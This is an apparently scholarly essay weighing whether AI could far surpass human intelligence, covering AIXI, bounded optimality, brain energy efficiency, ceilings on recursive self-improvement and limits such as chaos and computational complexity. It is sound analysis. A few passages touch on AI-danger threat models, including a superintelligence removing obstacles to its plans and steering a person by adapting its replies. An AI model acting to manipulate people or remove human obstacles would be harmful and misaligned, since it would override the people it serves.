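Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural, and nobody would choose one to compare a person with a machine, but they found no accepted definition of a natural language. An earlier attempt to favour languages that others can imitate with short programs turned out to have no solution. Requiring a short interpreter doesn't solve the problem either, because the requirement has to specify which language to interpret. In the 99% version above, the bad language needs only seven extra bits to run programs from the good one.

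Their result is therefore weaker than the claim that intelligence is arbitrary, but still damaging. Measures based on reasonable languages may well all rate a person as more intelligent than a thermostat, but there is no proof that they agree on closer cases or on how large any difference is. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to an earlier step in the argument for the weighting. It welcomes the attempt to define intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simple environments more weight. Without that reason, Legg and Hutter's weights are one choice among many, like the equal weights in the list of ten human abilities.

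### The best program for a given machine

It is odd to judge machines against an agent that no machine can run. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose a different ideal, the bounded-optimal agent, which runs the best program for a given machine in a given set of environments. If *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the average value of running program *l* on machine *M* in environments **E**, the bounded-optimal program is the *l* that maximizes *V*. The machine can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best.

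Their example is tournament chess. A perfectly rational player would make the best move at every moment, but no computer can always find it before its time runs out. A program that searches until it is certain would choose the right moves but lose on time, perhaps exceeding the limit by a factor of 10^50. However, only a finite number of programs (2 to the power of about 67 million) can fit in a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, so at least one of them must have the best average result against grandmasters, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

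They also give a simpler case that can be worked out in full. A machine has three ways of deciding what to do. The quickest takes 2 seconds and gives a decision worth 0.2, the next takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. The deadline falls at a random moment within 10 seconds, and a decision that isn't ready is worth nothing. The 7-second method beats the deadline 30% of the time, so on average it is worth 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. A second machine, twice as fast, changes the result:

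| Method | Value if instant | Average on the slow machine | Average on the fast machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slowest | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.455 |

Running several methods one after another does no better on either machine. The best program for the slow machine uses the middle method, and the best program for the fast one uses the slowest. An ideal agent that needed no time to think would get 0.7 on any machine. No other program on the slow machine would close the gap between 0.25 and 0.7, so the gap is not a fault in its program.

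Legg and Hutter deliberately leave the resources an agent uses out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This is sensible for comparing two agents that already exist, but a claim about how far AI could get ahead of people has to account for resources, because resources determine which agents can exist.

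Bounded optimality also changes the second premise, that an optimal agent would be far more capable than humans. The best program a pocket calculator could run would manage a company far worse than a mediocre manager would. The premise is therefore false for some machines, and anyone who asserts it has to say which machine they mean. It may well be true for the largest computers that people could build, but AIXI doesn't show that, because its definition assumes unlimited computation.

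### General relativity from a falling apple

Yudkowsky tried to convey the distance between people and an ideal reasoner in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale, the stars begin to flicker, one per second, either bright or dim. Over about six weeks, the flickers amount to some four million bits. People notice that the pattern nearly repeats every 32 bits, and again after 16,384, which suggests a picture on a grid. After years of work, physicists have two main theories, one of which is that the grid shows objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later, a second grid arrives and fits small movements in that space. The third contains enough information about acceleration to force a major correction, and by the fifth the physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

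The message turns out to be a video from slow and rather stupid aliens, whom the humans eventually outwit. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently. He writes that a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching an apple fall through a webcam would have come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one. His standard of efficiency is Solomonoff induction, AIXI's prediction method, which considers every program that fits the data and favours shorter ones.

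The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 that too many theories fit so little data. A few frames might show that the apple accelerates downwards at a constant rate, but this would also happen if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship or if the ground pulled on everything with a fixed force. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, so Occam's razor counts against it. Two apples falling side by side would even look like evidence against the theory that masses attract each other, since the apples don't visibly move closer.

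That attraction exists but is far too small for a webcam to detect. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton, and in ten seconds each would move about a millionth of a millimetre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, which is a mistake but doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a specially built balance in a sealed cage to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory. Telling general relativity apart from Newton's theory took centuries of precise observations of Mercury and photographs of starlight during an eclipse.

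titotal had also set readers a trap. He showed them a picture of an apple and one of some grass and invited them to work out how a superintelligence might get to general relativity from these. Both were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as inventing a hypothesis. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would think general relativity fairly probable. Yudkowsky wrote only that it would be under direct consideration, and an ideal reasoner has every hypothesis under consideration before it observes anything. On this weak reading, the claim is true of AIXI whether or not it sees the apple.

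The strong reading fails even under Solomonoff induction. Suppose the shortest program that contains general relativity and fits the video is 1,000 bits longer than one in which things just fall. The longer program starts out 2^1000 times less probable, and it can only catch up if it predicts parts of the video better. If both programs predict the same pixels, no number of frames will change the odds between them. Yudkowsky accepts the underlying principle, writing that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

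A defender can look for other correlations in the picture. Readers of titotal's post suggested that the way the camera bends different colours might reveal something about light. He replied that this would give the superintelligence more unknowns to work out, such as the temperature of the light source. Nobody has calculated how much physics can be inferred from an ordinary photograph, and it could be more than titotal thinks. He concedes that any real AI would have more information than this, but expects it to face the same limits, because some conclusions require the right instrument or an experiment that isolates one cause.

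Yudkowsky has a stronger case for a more modest claim, that more thought can extract more from the same evidence until the evidence runs out. The people in his story learn far more from the same bits than somebody glancing at the sky would, because there are many of them, they are clever, and they spend ten years on each frame. The limit varies from one question to another and need not be close to what people have achieved. As he notes, the output of a supernova is also limited, though it is enormous. He would bet that even a superintelligence won't come close to using its data efficiently, but not at extreme odds.

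### How far above

For a given reference language, no human can score higher than AIXI. Leike and Hutter also show that no policy a computer can run reaches AIXI's score exactly, so if a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, as most scientists assume, every human must score strictly lower. But policies a computer can run can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, so the gap could be very small. The theorems therefore don't establish the premise that the optimal agent is *far* above the human range.

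Even a measurement might not help, because simple environments dominate the score. If there were one environment for each program length, with a weight of 1/2 for the shortest, 1/4 for the next and so on, an agent that matched AIXI in the twenty simplest environments and earned nothing in the rest would lose less than a millionth of a point. The real list has many environments of each length, so the weights would shrink more slowly, but anything as complicated as a chess tournament or a war would still add almost nothing to the score. Two agents with almost identical scores could therefore differ enormously in the abilities that matter in a conflict.

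Genewein and colleagues suggest narrowing the measure to tasks that interest people, now or in the future. Removing the other tasks invalidates many of AIXI's guarantees. Giving those tasks less weight instead preserves the guarantees, but makes the size of the gap depend on how someone chooses the weights.

Two more ordinary facts are better evidence for the second premise. People are poor at mental arithmetic, as Yudkowsky pointed out, and a research field solves problems that none of its members could solve alone. These facts don't depend on a reference language, and they show that a system could outperform an individual human mind on tasks people care about, though not how much better than a research field a system could be.

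## How near to the optimum machines could come

No computer can run AIXI, so every real machine will fall short of the optimum. The third premise holds that machines can come close enough to the optimum to be far more intelligent than people. Its defenders usually start by noting that evolution had to build the brain out of living cells, keep it small enough for birth and run it on food, while engineers face none of these restrictions.

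### Brains and chips

Most of the figures below come from *Brain Efficiency*, a post by Jacob Cannell, who thinks highly of the brain's design. Genewein and colleagues mention the gigawatt sites and the books. The figure for human working memory is the usual textbook range.

| | Brain | Electronic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | up to 100 metres per second | about 150 million metres per second, half the speed of light |
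| Switching rate | up to about 1,000 times per second | about 1 billion times per second |
| Size | about one litre | as large as a building |
| Power | about 10 watts | about 300 watts for one graphics chip of 2021, around a gigawatt for the largest sites |
| Working memory | four to seven unrelated items | the text of several books |

Electronic parts carry signals and switch about a million times as fast as nerve cells. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 32 seconds. But fast parts don't guarantee fast thought, because speed also depends on how many steps must happen in a row. If someone recognises a face in half a second, the brain has had time for at most about 500 nerve firings in a row. It manages with so few by using billions of cells at once. A program that needed a million times as many steps in a row would be no faster than the person.

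In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as a person is smarter than a chimpanzee. The table is good evidence that engineers could turn a human-level program into a speed or collective superintelligence by running it on faster hardware or more hardware. It is weaker evidence for quality superintelligence, because only the row on working memory concerns something that would clearly make a single mind smarter.

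### What digital minds gain

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve. Fast input and output makes a mind quicker, as does fast internal processing. A quicker mind may give better answers before a deadline because it can consider more options, but a slower mind of the same kind could reach the same answers with more time.

A larger memory makes a mind better at thinking. Someone who reads a very long computer program has forgotten the beginning by the time they reach the end, and may never notice that two distant parts conflict. A mind that holds the whole program at once can notice the conflict without looking for it.

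Genewein and colleagues say that running more copies of a model, which lossless copying allows, would not make any one of them more intelligent, though the group might achieve far more. It is unclear how much a group of identical copies gains beyond dividing up the work, since human organisations also benefit from members with different skills. Substrate independence, the ability to run the same program on different computers, adds no intelligence by itself, but it lets a mind move to a larger or faster computer without relearning everything.

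The last advantage, sharing experience, can improve both the group and its members. If 1,000 copies each spend a year learning a different trade and then pool what they learned, every copy benefits from 1,000 years of experience. Pooling experience works less well for learning how to make decisions. A recording of an expert at work may leave out the information the expert acted on, so a copy that learns from the recording may imitate the action in the wrong circumstances.

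Digital machines may also have a disadvantage in forming concepts. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep, general concepts because they can take in and share so little information. A machine that can take in far more has less need to condense what it learns, so it may form different concepts or none. Training on human text seems to give machines many of our concepts, but nobody knows whether that is enough.

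### Is the brain already efficient?

Cannell mainly argues that the brain wastes little energy. Physics sets a minimum, the Landauer limit, on the heat a computer releases when it erases one bit of information. At room temperature it is about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell argues that the practical minimum is much higher. A reliable switch needs about one electronvolt, sending signals along wires also uses energy, and each connection between nerve cells does a rough multiplication that takes many thousands of charged particles. He estimates that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a device of its size. A 2021 graphics chip did a similar amount of computation with 30 times the power.

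Cannell also explains the brain's slowness by its limited energy. Energy use rises in proportion to speed, so a brain that ran a thousand times faster would need 10 kilowatts, and one that ran a million times faster would need 10 megawatts, which in a volume of one litre would make it hotter than the surface of the sun. With only 10 watts, a brain can have a huge, slow memory or a tiny, fast one, and Cannell thinks the huge one is better for a creature that has to learn from a lifetime of experience. Chips are designed the opposite way. One graphics chip of 2021 could do a brain's computation at the brain's speed, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory. The thousand or so chips needed to hold one artificial brain could therefore run about a thousand copies of it.

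Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. If so, hardware could keep improving long after machines match the brain. This would take perhaps two decades at past rates, or much less time if AI does the research. Cannell thinks the brain is already near the physical limit, which would mean that engineers will have made most of the possible improvements by the time machines match it.

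*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, argues that he mistakes the limits of present engineering for limits of physics. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy in a switch, even a very reliable one. By the reply's figures, Cannell allows about 6,000 electronvolts for one multiplication, but a digital circuit could in theory do it with 0.32, about 19,000 times less. Moving information also has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

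Cannell answered in the comments that he had meant only conventional computers, which can't recover this energy, and that computers that could recover it may never be practical. He agreed that he should say so more carefully. His estimate may therefore be a good guide to the next few generations of chips. But the third premise is about what machines could ever achieve, and on that question the reply to his estimate is stronger.

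Even if Cannell is right, he has estimated only how much thinking a machine can do *per watt*. A machine with the brain's efficiency and a gigawatt of power could do the work of 100 million brains. One commenter made a similar point, that people can just build more chips. Cannell objected that this takes time and money, but that makes superintelligence expensive rather than impossible. He also thinks that the brain's software is close to efficient, but he calls his argument for this "softer and less quantitative", and good hardware design is weak evidence that the brain uses its hardware well.

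### Are people already general enough?

Another objection is that machines could be faster and more numerous than people but not smarter in kind, which would allow speed or collective superintelligence but rule out quality superintelligence. On this view, people are already general thinkers because they can learn any subject and use paper when their memory fails, and no kind of mind could be smarter than one that can follow any chain of reasoning.

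Yampolskiy (2017) explains in *The Singularity May Be Near* that the formal version of this idea relies on the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a universal Turing machine can. No real person has either. A modern processor does about a billion simple steps per second. Someone doing one step per second by hand, eight hours every day, would need 95 years to repeat one second of that work and about 342,000 years to repeat an hour of it.

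Ninety-five people could do the 95 years' work in one year if it can be divided. But if each step depends on the one before, extra people don't help, and each generation would have to hand its notes to the next. The people doing the work also might not understand the result. Paper can store a million intermediate results, but a person can look at only a few at a time, and may not notice that a result on page 3 explains one on page 40,000.

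The objection's standard would also make Einstein and a person of very modest ability equally intelligent, because either could carry out the same simple steps given unlimited time and paper. The standard therefore leaves out whatever makes Einstein better at physics.

Among other things, it leaves out the ability to find a line of reasoning, which is much harder than following one. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps to solve. One thinker sees ten plausible options at each step, and another has better judgement and sees only two. The first may have to try 10^20 sequences, and the second about a million. If the first thinker ran a million times faster, it would still take about 100 million times as long as the second. No computer could be fast enough to make up the difference, even if someone still called the second thinker's lead a matter of speed. Genewein and colleagues likewise argue that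 in AI research, adding computing power to blind search fails on almost every realistic problem, and that the big advances have come from searching more cleverly.

This also limits what people can infer from fast hardware. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) adapts an example from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge to argue that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has given a dog thousands of years of training, and that a dog's brain is a neural network much like ours, so the claim is speculation until someone simulates a dog. Nobody has done that experiment, but the third premise can be defended even if the dog would fail, because a fast copy of a good scientist would start with a scientist's abilities. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of such copies, each running far faster than a person,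 would together be superintelligent.

### Where self-improvement could stop

Machines might also become smarter in kind through recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better successor. Discussions of this process sometimes assume that it would end only at perfect intelligence. Ord lists six ceilings that it could meet, and only the first is the optimum itself:

1. **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it could lose a game in which its opponent started with a large enough advantage.
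2. **Resources.** A mind that drew on a whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that drew on a single star, but reaching other stars would take a very long time.
3. **Hardware type.** The best possible silicon chip may do far less computation than physics allows. Cannell's estimate concerns this ceiling, since it assumes conventional computers.
4. **Algorithm type.** The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best program for the same computer. An AI that stopped here would not even be bounded-optimal in Russell and Subramanian's sense.
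5. **Training data.** People have never written down much of what they know, and they can't put some of it into words.
6. **Earlier stalls.** The first AI to improve itself may have weaknesses that stop the process before it meets any of the other limits.

An AI could get past some of these limits by inventing a new kind of chip or program, but it would have to do so while still subject to them. Genewein and colleagues call a version of this problem the abstraction barrier. They imagine training a modern AI system on as much text as today's systems get, but only on science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this system would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. Today's systems may similarly be confined to the concepts people already have.

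Machines can sometimes make their own data. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by learning from games against itself, but the rules of chess determine who has won. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI also comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off on problems whose answers it can't.

#### How a fast rise can end early

Ord uses the logistic equation, a standard model of growth that levels off, to show how a rise can meet a ceiling:

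growth rate of *A* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*

Here *A* is capability, *k* determines how fast it grows at first, and *K* is the ceiling. While *A* is far below *K*, the second term is tiny and growth is almost exactly exponential. When *A* reaches *K*, the two terms cancel and growth stops.

For example, suppose the best human scores 1 on a scale where the optimum is 1 million. An AI starts at 1, and *k* is set so that its score would double every month without a ceiling. The table compares a ceiling of 50 with a ceiling at the optimum.

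| Months | Capability with a ceiling of 50 | Capability with a ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 28 | 64 |
| 12 | 49 | 4,079 |
| 24 | 50 | about 944,000 |

After a month the two differ by 2%, which is probably too little for any test of AI to detect. Nobody could tell from the first few months which ceiling the AI was heading for. The AI that stops at 50 gets only 1/20,000 of the way to the optimum, yet on this scale it is 50 times as capable as the best human. The third premise can therefore be true of machines that never come near the optimum. It could also be false after a promising start, if the ceiling were at 1.2.

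Growth may also slow long before capability reaches its limit. Ray Solomonoff, who devised the method of prediction that AIXI uses, imagined in 1985 that AIs might take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AIs would then think twice as fast, so the next would take one year, the one after that half a year, and so on, with infinitely many doublings in four years. Ord calls this impractical and thinks it very unlikely that the time per round could shrink to zero, because steps such as training a new model or manufacturing a chip probably have a minimum duration. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up for a while, settle into a fast but steady exponential and finally level off.

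### Diminishing returns

Each improvement might also be smaller than the last. Walsh gives the example of an AI whose every gain is half the one before. If it starts at 1 and first gains 1/2, its intelligence is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...

which never gets past 2, however many times the AI improves itself. Yampolskiy replies that gains can shrink forever without having a limit. The sum

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...

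eventually passes every number. He adds that an AI might get better at finding improvements as it goes, in which case its gains need not shrink at all.

His mathematics is correct, but the second sum grows very slowly. After ten gains it is about 3, while Walsh's is 1.999. Getting it past 10 takes more than 12,000 gains, which is over 1,000 years at one a month, or about 34 years at one a day. Ord shows that even these shrinking gains would pass every level by a fixed date if the time per gain fell to zero quickly enough, but he doubts that it can. The two sums, neither of which is based on measurements of AI, therefore show only that diminishing returns don't settle whether there is a ceiling.

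Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, reaches a more sceptical conclusion from Bostrom's own model, in which

growth rate of intelligence = effort / resistance

Effort is the work that goes into improving the AI, and it rises with the AI's intelligence because the AI does some of the work. Resistance is how hard the AI is to improve. If resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that resistance may rise too, because the AI will make the easy improvements first. If effort and resistance both rise linearly with intelligence, intelligence eventually grows by a roughly constant amount each year.

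Suppose intelligence *I* starts at 1, effort equals *I* and time is in years. With resistance fixed at 1, intelligence reaches 100 in 4.6 years and 1,000 in 6.9. If resistance is 1 + *I*/10 instead, intelligence takes 14.5 years to reach 100 and 107 to reach 1,000. Benthall infers there would be no explosion and much less danger. But intelligence never stops rising in his model, so the machine would still end up far ahead of people, although they would have more time to prepare.

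His other argument does concern a ceiling. He treats prediction as a central part of intelligence and says that prediction depends on accurate calculation, speed, starting assumptions and data. Calculation can't be better than perfect, and speed can't exceed what the hardware allows. An AI can't intelligently choose better starting assumptions without learning from data, and it has to interact with the world to get more data. Benthall concludes that an AI can't get far by rewriting its own program. This would follow if AI were already close to perfect calculation and to the best use of its hardware, but he gives no evidence that it is, and an AI far from those limits would still have plenty of room to improve.

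Another objection is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own ability to do it. Walsh regards this as one of the strongest objections, and Yampolskiy thinks it is probably the strongest. Walsh pointed out in 2016 that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech without improving the methods that trained them. That evidence is now out of date, because AI helps with AI research. Ord's examples include writing code for new systems and running experiments to improve them. The objection still applies to full automation, because helping people with research is much easier than doing all of it.

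Hyperbolic growth, if sustained, would pass every finite level by a fixed date. Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), call such sustained growth a strong assumption and add that friction usually slows it long before that date. Friction arises partly because research gets harder. They quote an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

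Artificial researchers could make up for this quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, spending on computers grows 2.5-fold, computation per dollar 1.5-fold and the efficiency of AI programs threefold. Multiplied together and rounded down, these give a tenfold yearly increase in what AI developers can run. If these trends continued, developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. But the extra researchers would still have to wait for experiments on living things and for factories to make the next chips.

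Walsh doesn't doubt that machines will surpass people. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but he denied that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the upper limit of intelligence, but also little reason to think that the limit must be far above it.

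## How much room tasks leave above human skill

No agent, however intelligent, can beat a person at a task that the person already does perfectly. An optimal agent can therefore be far better than people only at tasks where people fall far short of the best possible performance. This matters to arguments for AI danger because, according to AI Impacts, people should expect a serious disadvantage against a superintelligence if they fall far short on many important skills. They might not be at much of a disadvantage if they are close to the best possible performance on many skills, perhaps with the help of specialised AI.

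A task can leave little room above human skill because it is very easy or very hard. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give noughts and crosses as an easy case, since people can play it almost perfectly. Predicting whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year is a hard one. Nobody can do much better than looking up how often it rains there at that time of year, and a superintelligence probably couldn't either.

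### From draughts to Go

Draughts is much harder than noughts and crosses, yet the best human players came close to perfect play. Researchers proved in 2007 that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so a perfect player can win only when its opponent errs. Marion Tinsley, who drew six games with the computer program Chinook in 1994, rarely made mistakes and lost fewer than ten games in a career of more than forty years. A perfect player would probably have drawn most of its games against him. Against a beginner, both Tinsley and a perfect player would have won almost every time.

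People also do well at small travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes, and a computer checking a billion per second would need almost two years to try them all. Yet people who draw a route through 10 or 20 points by eye usually come within a few per cent of the shortest, so even a perfect agent could shorten the route by only those few per cent. With many more cities, a person can no longer take in the whole map. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a computer-generated route through 1,904,711 cities from 2007 that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

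Chess leaves much more room above the best humans. Gwern compares the peak Elo rating of Magnus Carlsen, the world's best player (about 2882), with that of Komodo, probably the top engine in 2016 (3358). The difference gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game and, if there were no draws, a 99.8% chance of winning a best-of-five match. Stockfish 18's rating of 3612 would raise the expected score to 98.5%. However, these figures mix human and engine ratings, and a rough conversion between the two would lower Stockfish's expected score to about 94%.

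Handicap games avoid this problem because they show how large a head start the best humans need to compete with a program. In 2016 Komodo played four games against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, giving him extra material or extra moves at the start, and won the match by 2½ to 1½. In Go, the program Fine Art gave Ke Jie a two-stone handicap in January 2018 and beat him. Nobody has solved either game, so these results give only a lower bound on the headroom. A perfect player might be able to give a much larger handicap.

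People also can't close the gap by teaming up with a machine. According to Gwern, by 2018 a human partner no longer improved an AI's play at Go. The human in such a team does best by playing whatever the program suggests. This weakens the hope that specialised AI would keep people close to the best possible performance, at least on tasks like Go.

### Limits on any agent

Real tasks have ceilings too, although they are harder to locate than those of board games. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a superintelligence:

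| Limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Physics | Sending signals faster than light, or storing unlimited information in a finite space with finite energy |
| Real time | Hurrying an experiment on an organism, an economy or the weather, unless a simulation is precise enough to replace it |
| Physical manipulation | Building things without time, energy and materials, or arranging matter in every way that logic allows |
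| Ignorance | Predicting or controlling things perfectly from incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements |
| Complexity | Solving problems that need more computation than any machine could supply |
| Logic | Answering every question by a general method, such as whether any given program will ever stop |

They add that these limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. The speed of light, for example, limits how fast a computer can work, but signals in the brain travel more than a million times slower than light, which leaves plenty of room above the brain's speed. Of the listed limits, imprecise measurement, complexity and the need for experiments bear more directly on how far an AI could surpass people.

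### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every *T* days, a forecast stays useful for

*T* × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error) days.

Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is 32 times its starting size. The forecast stays useful for five doublings, or ten days. Measuring the atmosphere twice as precisely allows one more doubling, which adds only two days. A 20-day forecast would need measurements 32 times as precise as the original, and a 30-day forecast about 1,000 times as precise.

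Real weather forecasts do stop being useful at about this point. In 2023 Heninger and Johnson wrote that simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a guess based on a place's past climate. Heninger and Johnson suspect that the steady improvement in short-range forecasts took exponentially more computing power. The forum post *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* puts the limit of weather prediction at two weeks. If both figures are right, even a perfect forecaster could see only about four days further ahead than the simulations of 2023.

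A task can leave more room above human skill when people are far from the limit of precision. Heninger (2023) calculates that in pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's disks. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom grows as large as the disks. Nobody can launch a ball more precisely than that, so no agent can predict a thirteenth bounce. Someone who could place the ball only to within a millimetre would lose track of it after about two bounces, so even this low limit is about six times what that person could manage.

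A pinball player also has flippers, and doesn't need to predict 12 bounces to keep the ball in play. The player can watch the ball and react each time it comes down. Gwern makes the same point with a remark attributed to von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." On a discussion forum, a reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replied that a good planner would make plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. A casino, for instance, can't predict where the roulette ball will land, but it makes a steady profit because it knows the odds.

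Heninger and Johnson accept that an agent can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when it can't predict the details, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. But in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely over the long term. This would rule out a script that works whatever the person does, but it would be less of an obstacle to an AI that adjusts what it says after each reply.

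Another reader under the forum version objected that a task can leave room above human skill even when omniscience is impossible. A general who can't foresee the weather in three weeks can still be far better than his opponent at moving supplies. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* concludes that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do but doesn't stop it from outsmarting humanity. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a paper first written in 2016, likewise finds real limits to prediction but expects AI to be able to improve substantially on people. Chaos therefore leaves little room above human skill in some tasks, so the argument for danger has to rely on other tasks.

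### Complexity

Some writers argue that computational complexity would keep any AI close to the human level. Many important problems become so much harder as they grow that extra computing power barely helps. A fast computer would take about two years to try every route through 20 cities, but nearly ten million years to try every route through 25. On this view, a much more powerful mind could solve only slightly larger problems than people can, would gain only slightly more from doing so, and would have little effect on the world.

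Gwern thinks every step of this argument is questionable or false. The travelling-salesman problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case exactly in a reasonable time. But few people need such a guarantee. Real maps are much easier than the worst cases, and programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. They can find almost perfect routes through nearly two million. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot with poor eyesight can find its way if somebody paints lines on the floor.

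Complexity theory also leaves out how fast a particular machine is. It describes how quickly the work grows as a problem gets larger, and that growth can be the same for two agents even if one is a million times faster. Suppose the work of planning a route doubles with each city added. The faster agent could then handle about 20 more cities in the same time. If the slower agent can manage 10 cities, that triples the size of the problem, but if it can manage 1,000, the gain is only about 2%.

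The systems theorist Francis Heylighen relies on a similar explosion of possibilities in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He notes that a chess player has about 30 possible moves per turn, so a game of 60 turns can go in 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, ways. This is more than the number of particles in the universe, and too many for any computer to examine. He concludes that no AI could achieve a goal such as eliminating every potential obstacle to its plans, because it would have to consider termites, sunspots, nesting birds and countless other things, as well as how its precautions might interfere with one another.

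Heylighen is right about eliminating *every* obstacle. But chess engines beat every human without examining all possible games, and an AI could likewise do well by dealing with the few obstacles most likely to matter. His other example counts against his argument. He calculates that a language model could in principle give 10^2000 different 500-word answers, yet models write useful answers in seconds. He attributes this to their having learned what is relevant from human writing, and absorbed human values along with it. That may be true of language models, but AlphaZero learned which chess moves were worth considering without any human games.

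#### What a small advantage is worth

Even where an AI could do only slightly better than people, the advantage might be worth a lot. Gwern gives the example of a delivery company that removes the last 1 or 2% of inefficiency from its planning. Suppose the company takes in $100 million a year and spends $97 million, of which $50 million depends on how far its vans drive. People who draw a route by eye make it a few per cent longer than it needs to be. Shortening the routes by 2% would save $1 million and raise the company's profit from $3 million to $4 million.

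Ramez Naam, a technology writer, applied complexity to the design of AI itself. He argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern replies that this makes no sense as it stands, since the AI could produce a mind 100% as intelligent as itself by copying itself. He adds that an AI could use more computers, whereas Naam's model keeps computing power fixed.

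Gwern has good answers to people who think computational complexity makes a powerful AI impossible, but he doesn't show how far an AI could surpass people in politics, war or science. He writes that complexity theory shows at most that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent, and that working out the real limits would take a much more detailed analysis of particular tasks and of the resources an AI could obtain.

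### Questions that need experiments

Thinking can't replace missing data. Heylighen gives the example of crime statistics, which may show roughly when and where crime is most likely. No system could use them to predict who will commit which crime and exactly when, because nobody has reliable records of what people feel and do from minute to minute. He argues that reasoning ability has diminishing returns in such domains. Like Benthall, he also argues that an AI can't learn much about the world by working only on itself.

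Suppose, for example, that a new drug reduces the share of patients who die within five years from 10% to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical standard, researchers need to follow about 13,500 patients in each of two groups for five years. A brilliant statistician who started with the same information about the patients would need about the same number. Human statisticians already analyse such trials nearly as well as anyone could, so there is little headroom in that part of the work.

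Deciding what to test may leave much more room for improvement. A superintelligence might choose a drug that halves deaths, so that a trial would need only about 430 patients per group. It might also find a sign in the blood that shows within weeks whether the drug is working, or run hundreds of trials at once. These would all speed up progress, but somebody would still have to recruit patients, give them the drug and wait. Heylighen thinks that people working together, aided by AI and instruments, are best placed to gather such data. That is a reasonable description of science today, but it doesn't show that an AI with robots or human employees couldn't do the same.

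### Forecasting world events

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that there are relatively few real-world mental tasks at which AI can far surpass people, as it has in chess. At many others, they think people already do about as well as anyone could, and chance causes most of the remaining error. They offered a test of this view by predicting that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The prediction applies particularly to teams, and especially to teams with simple automated tools.

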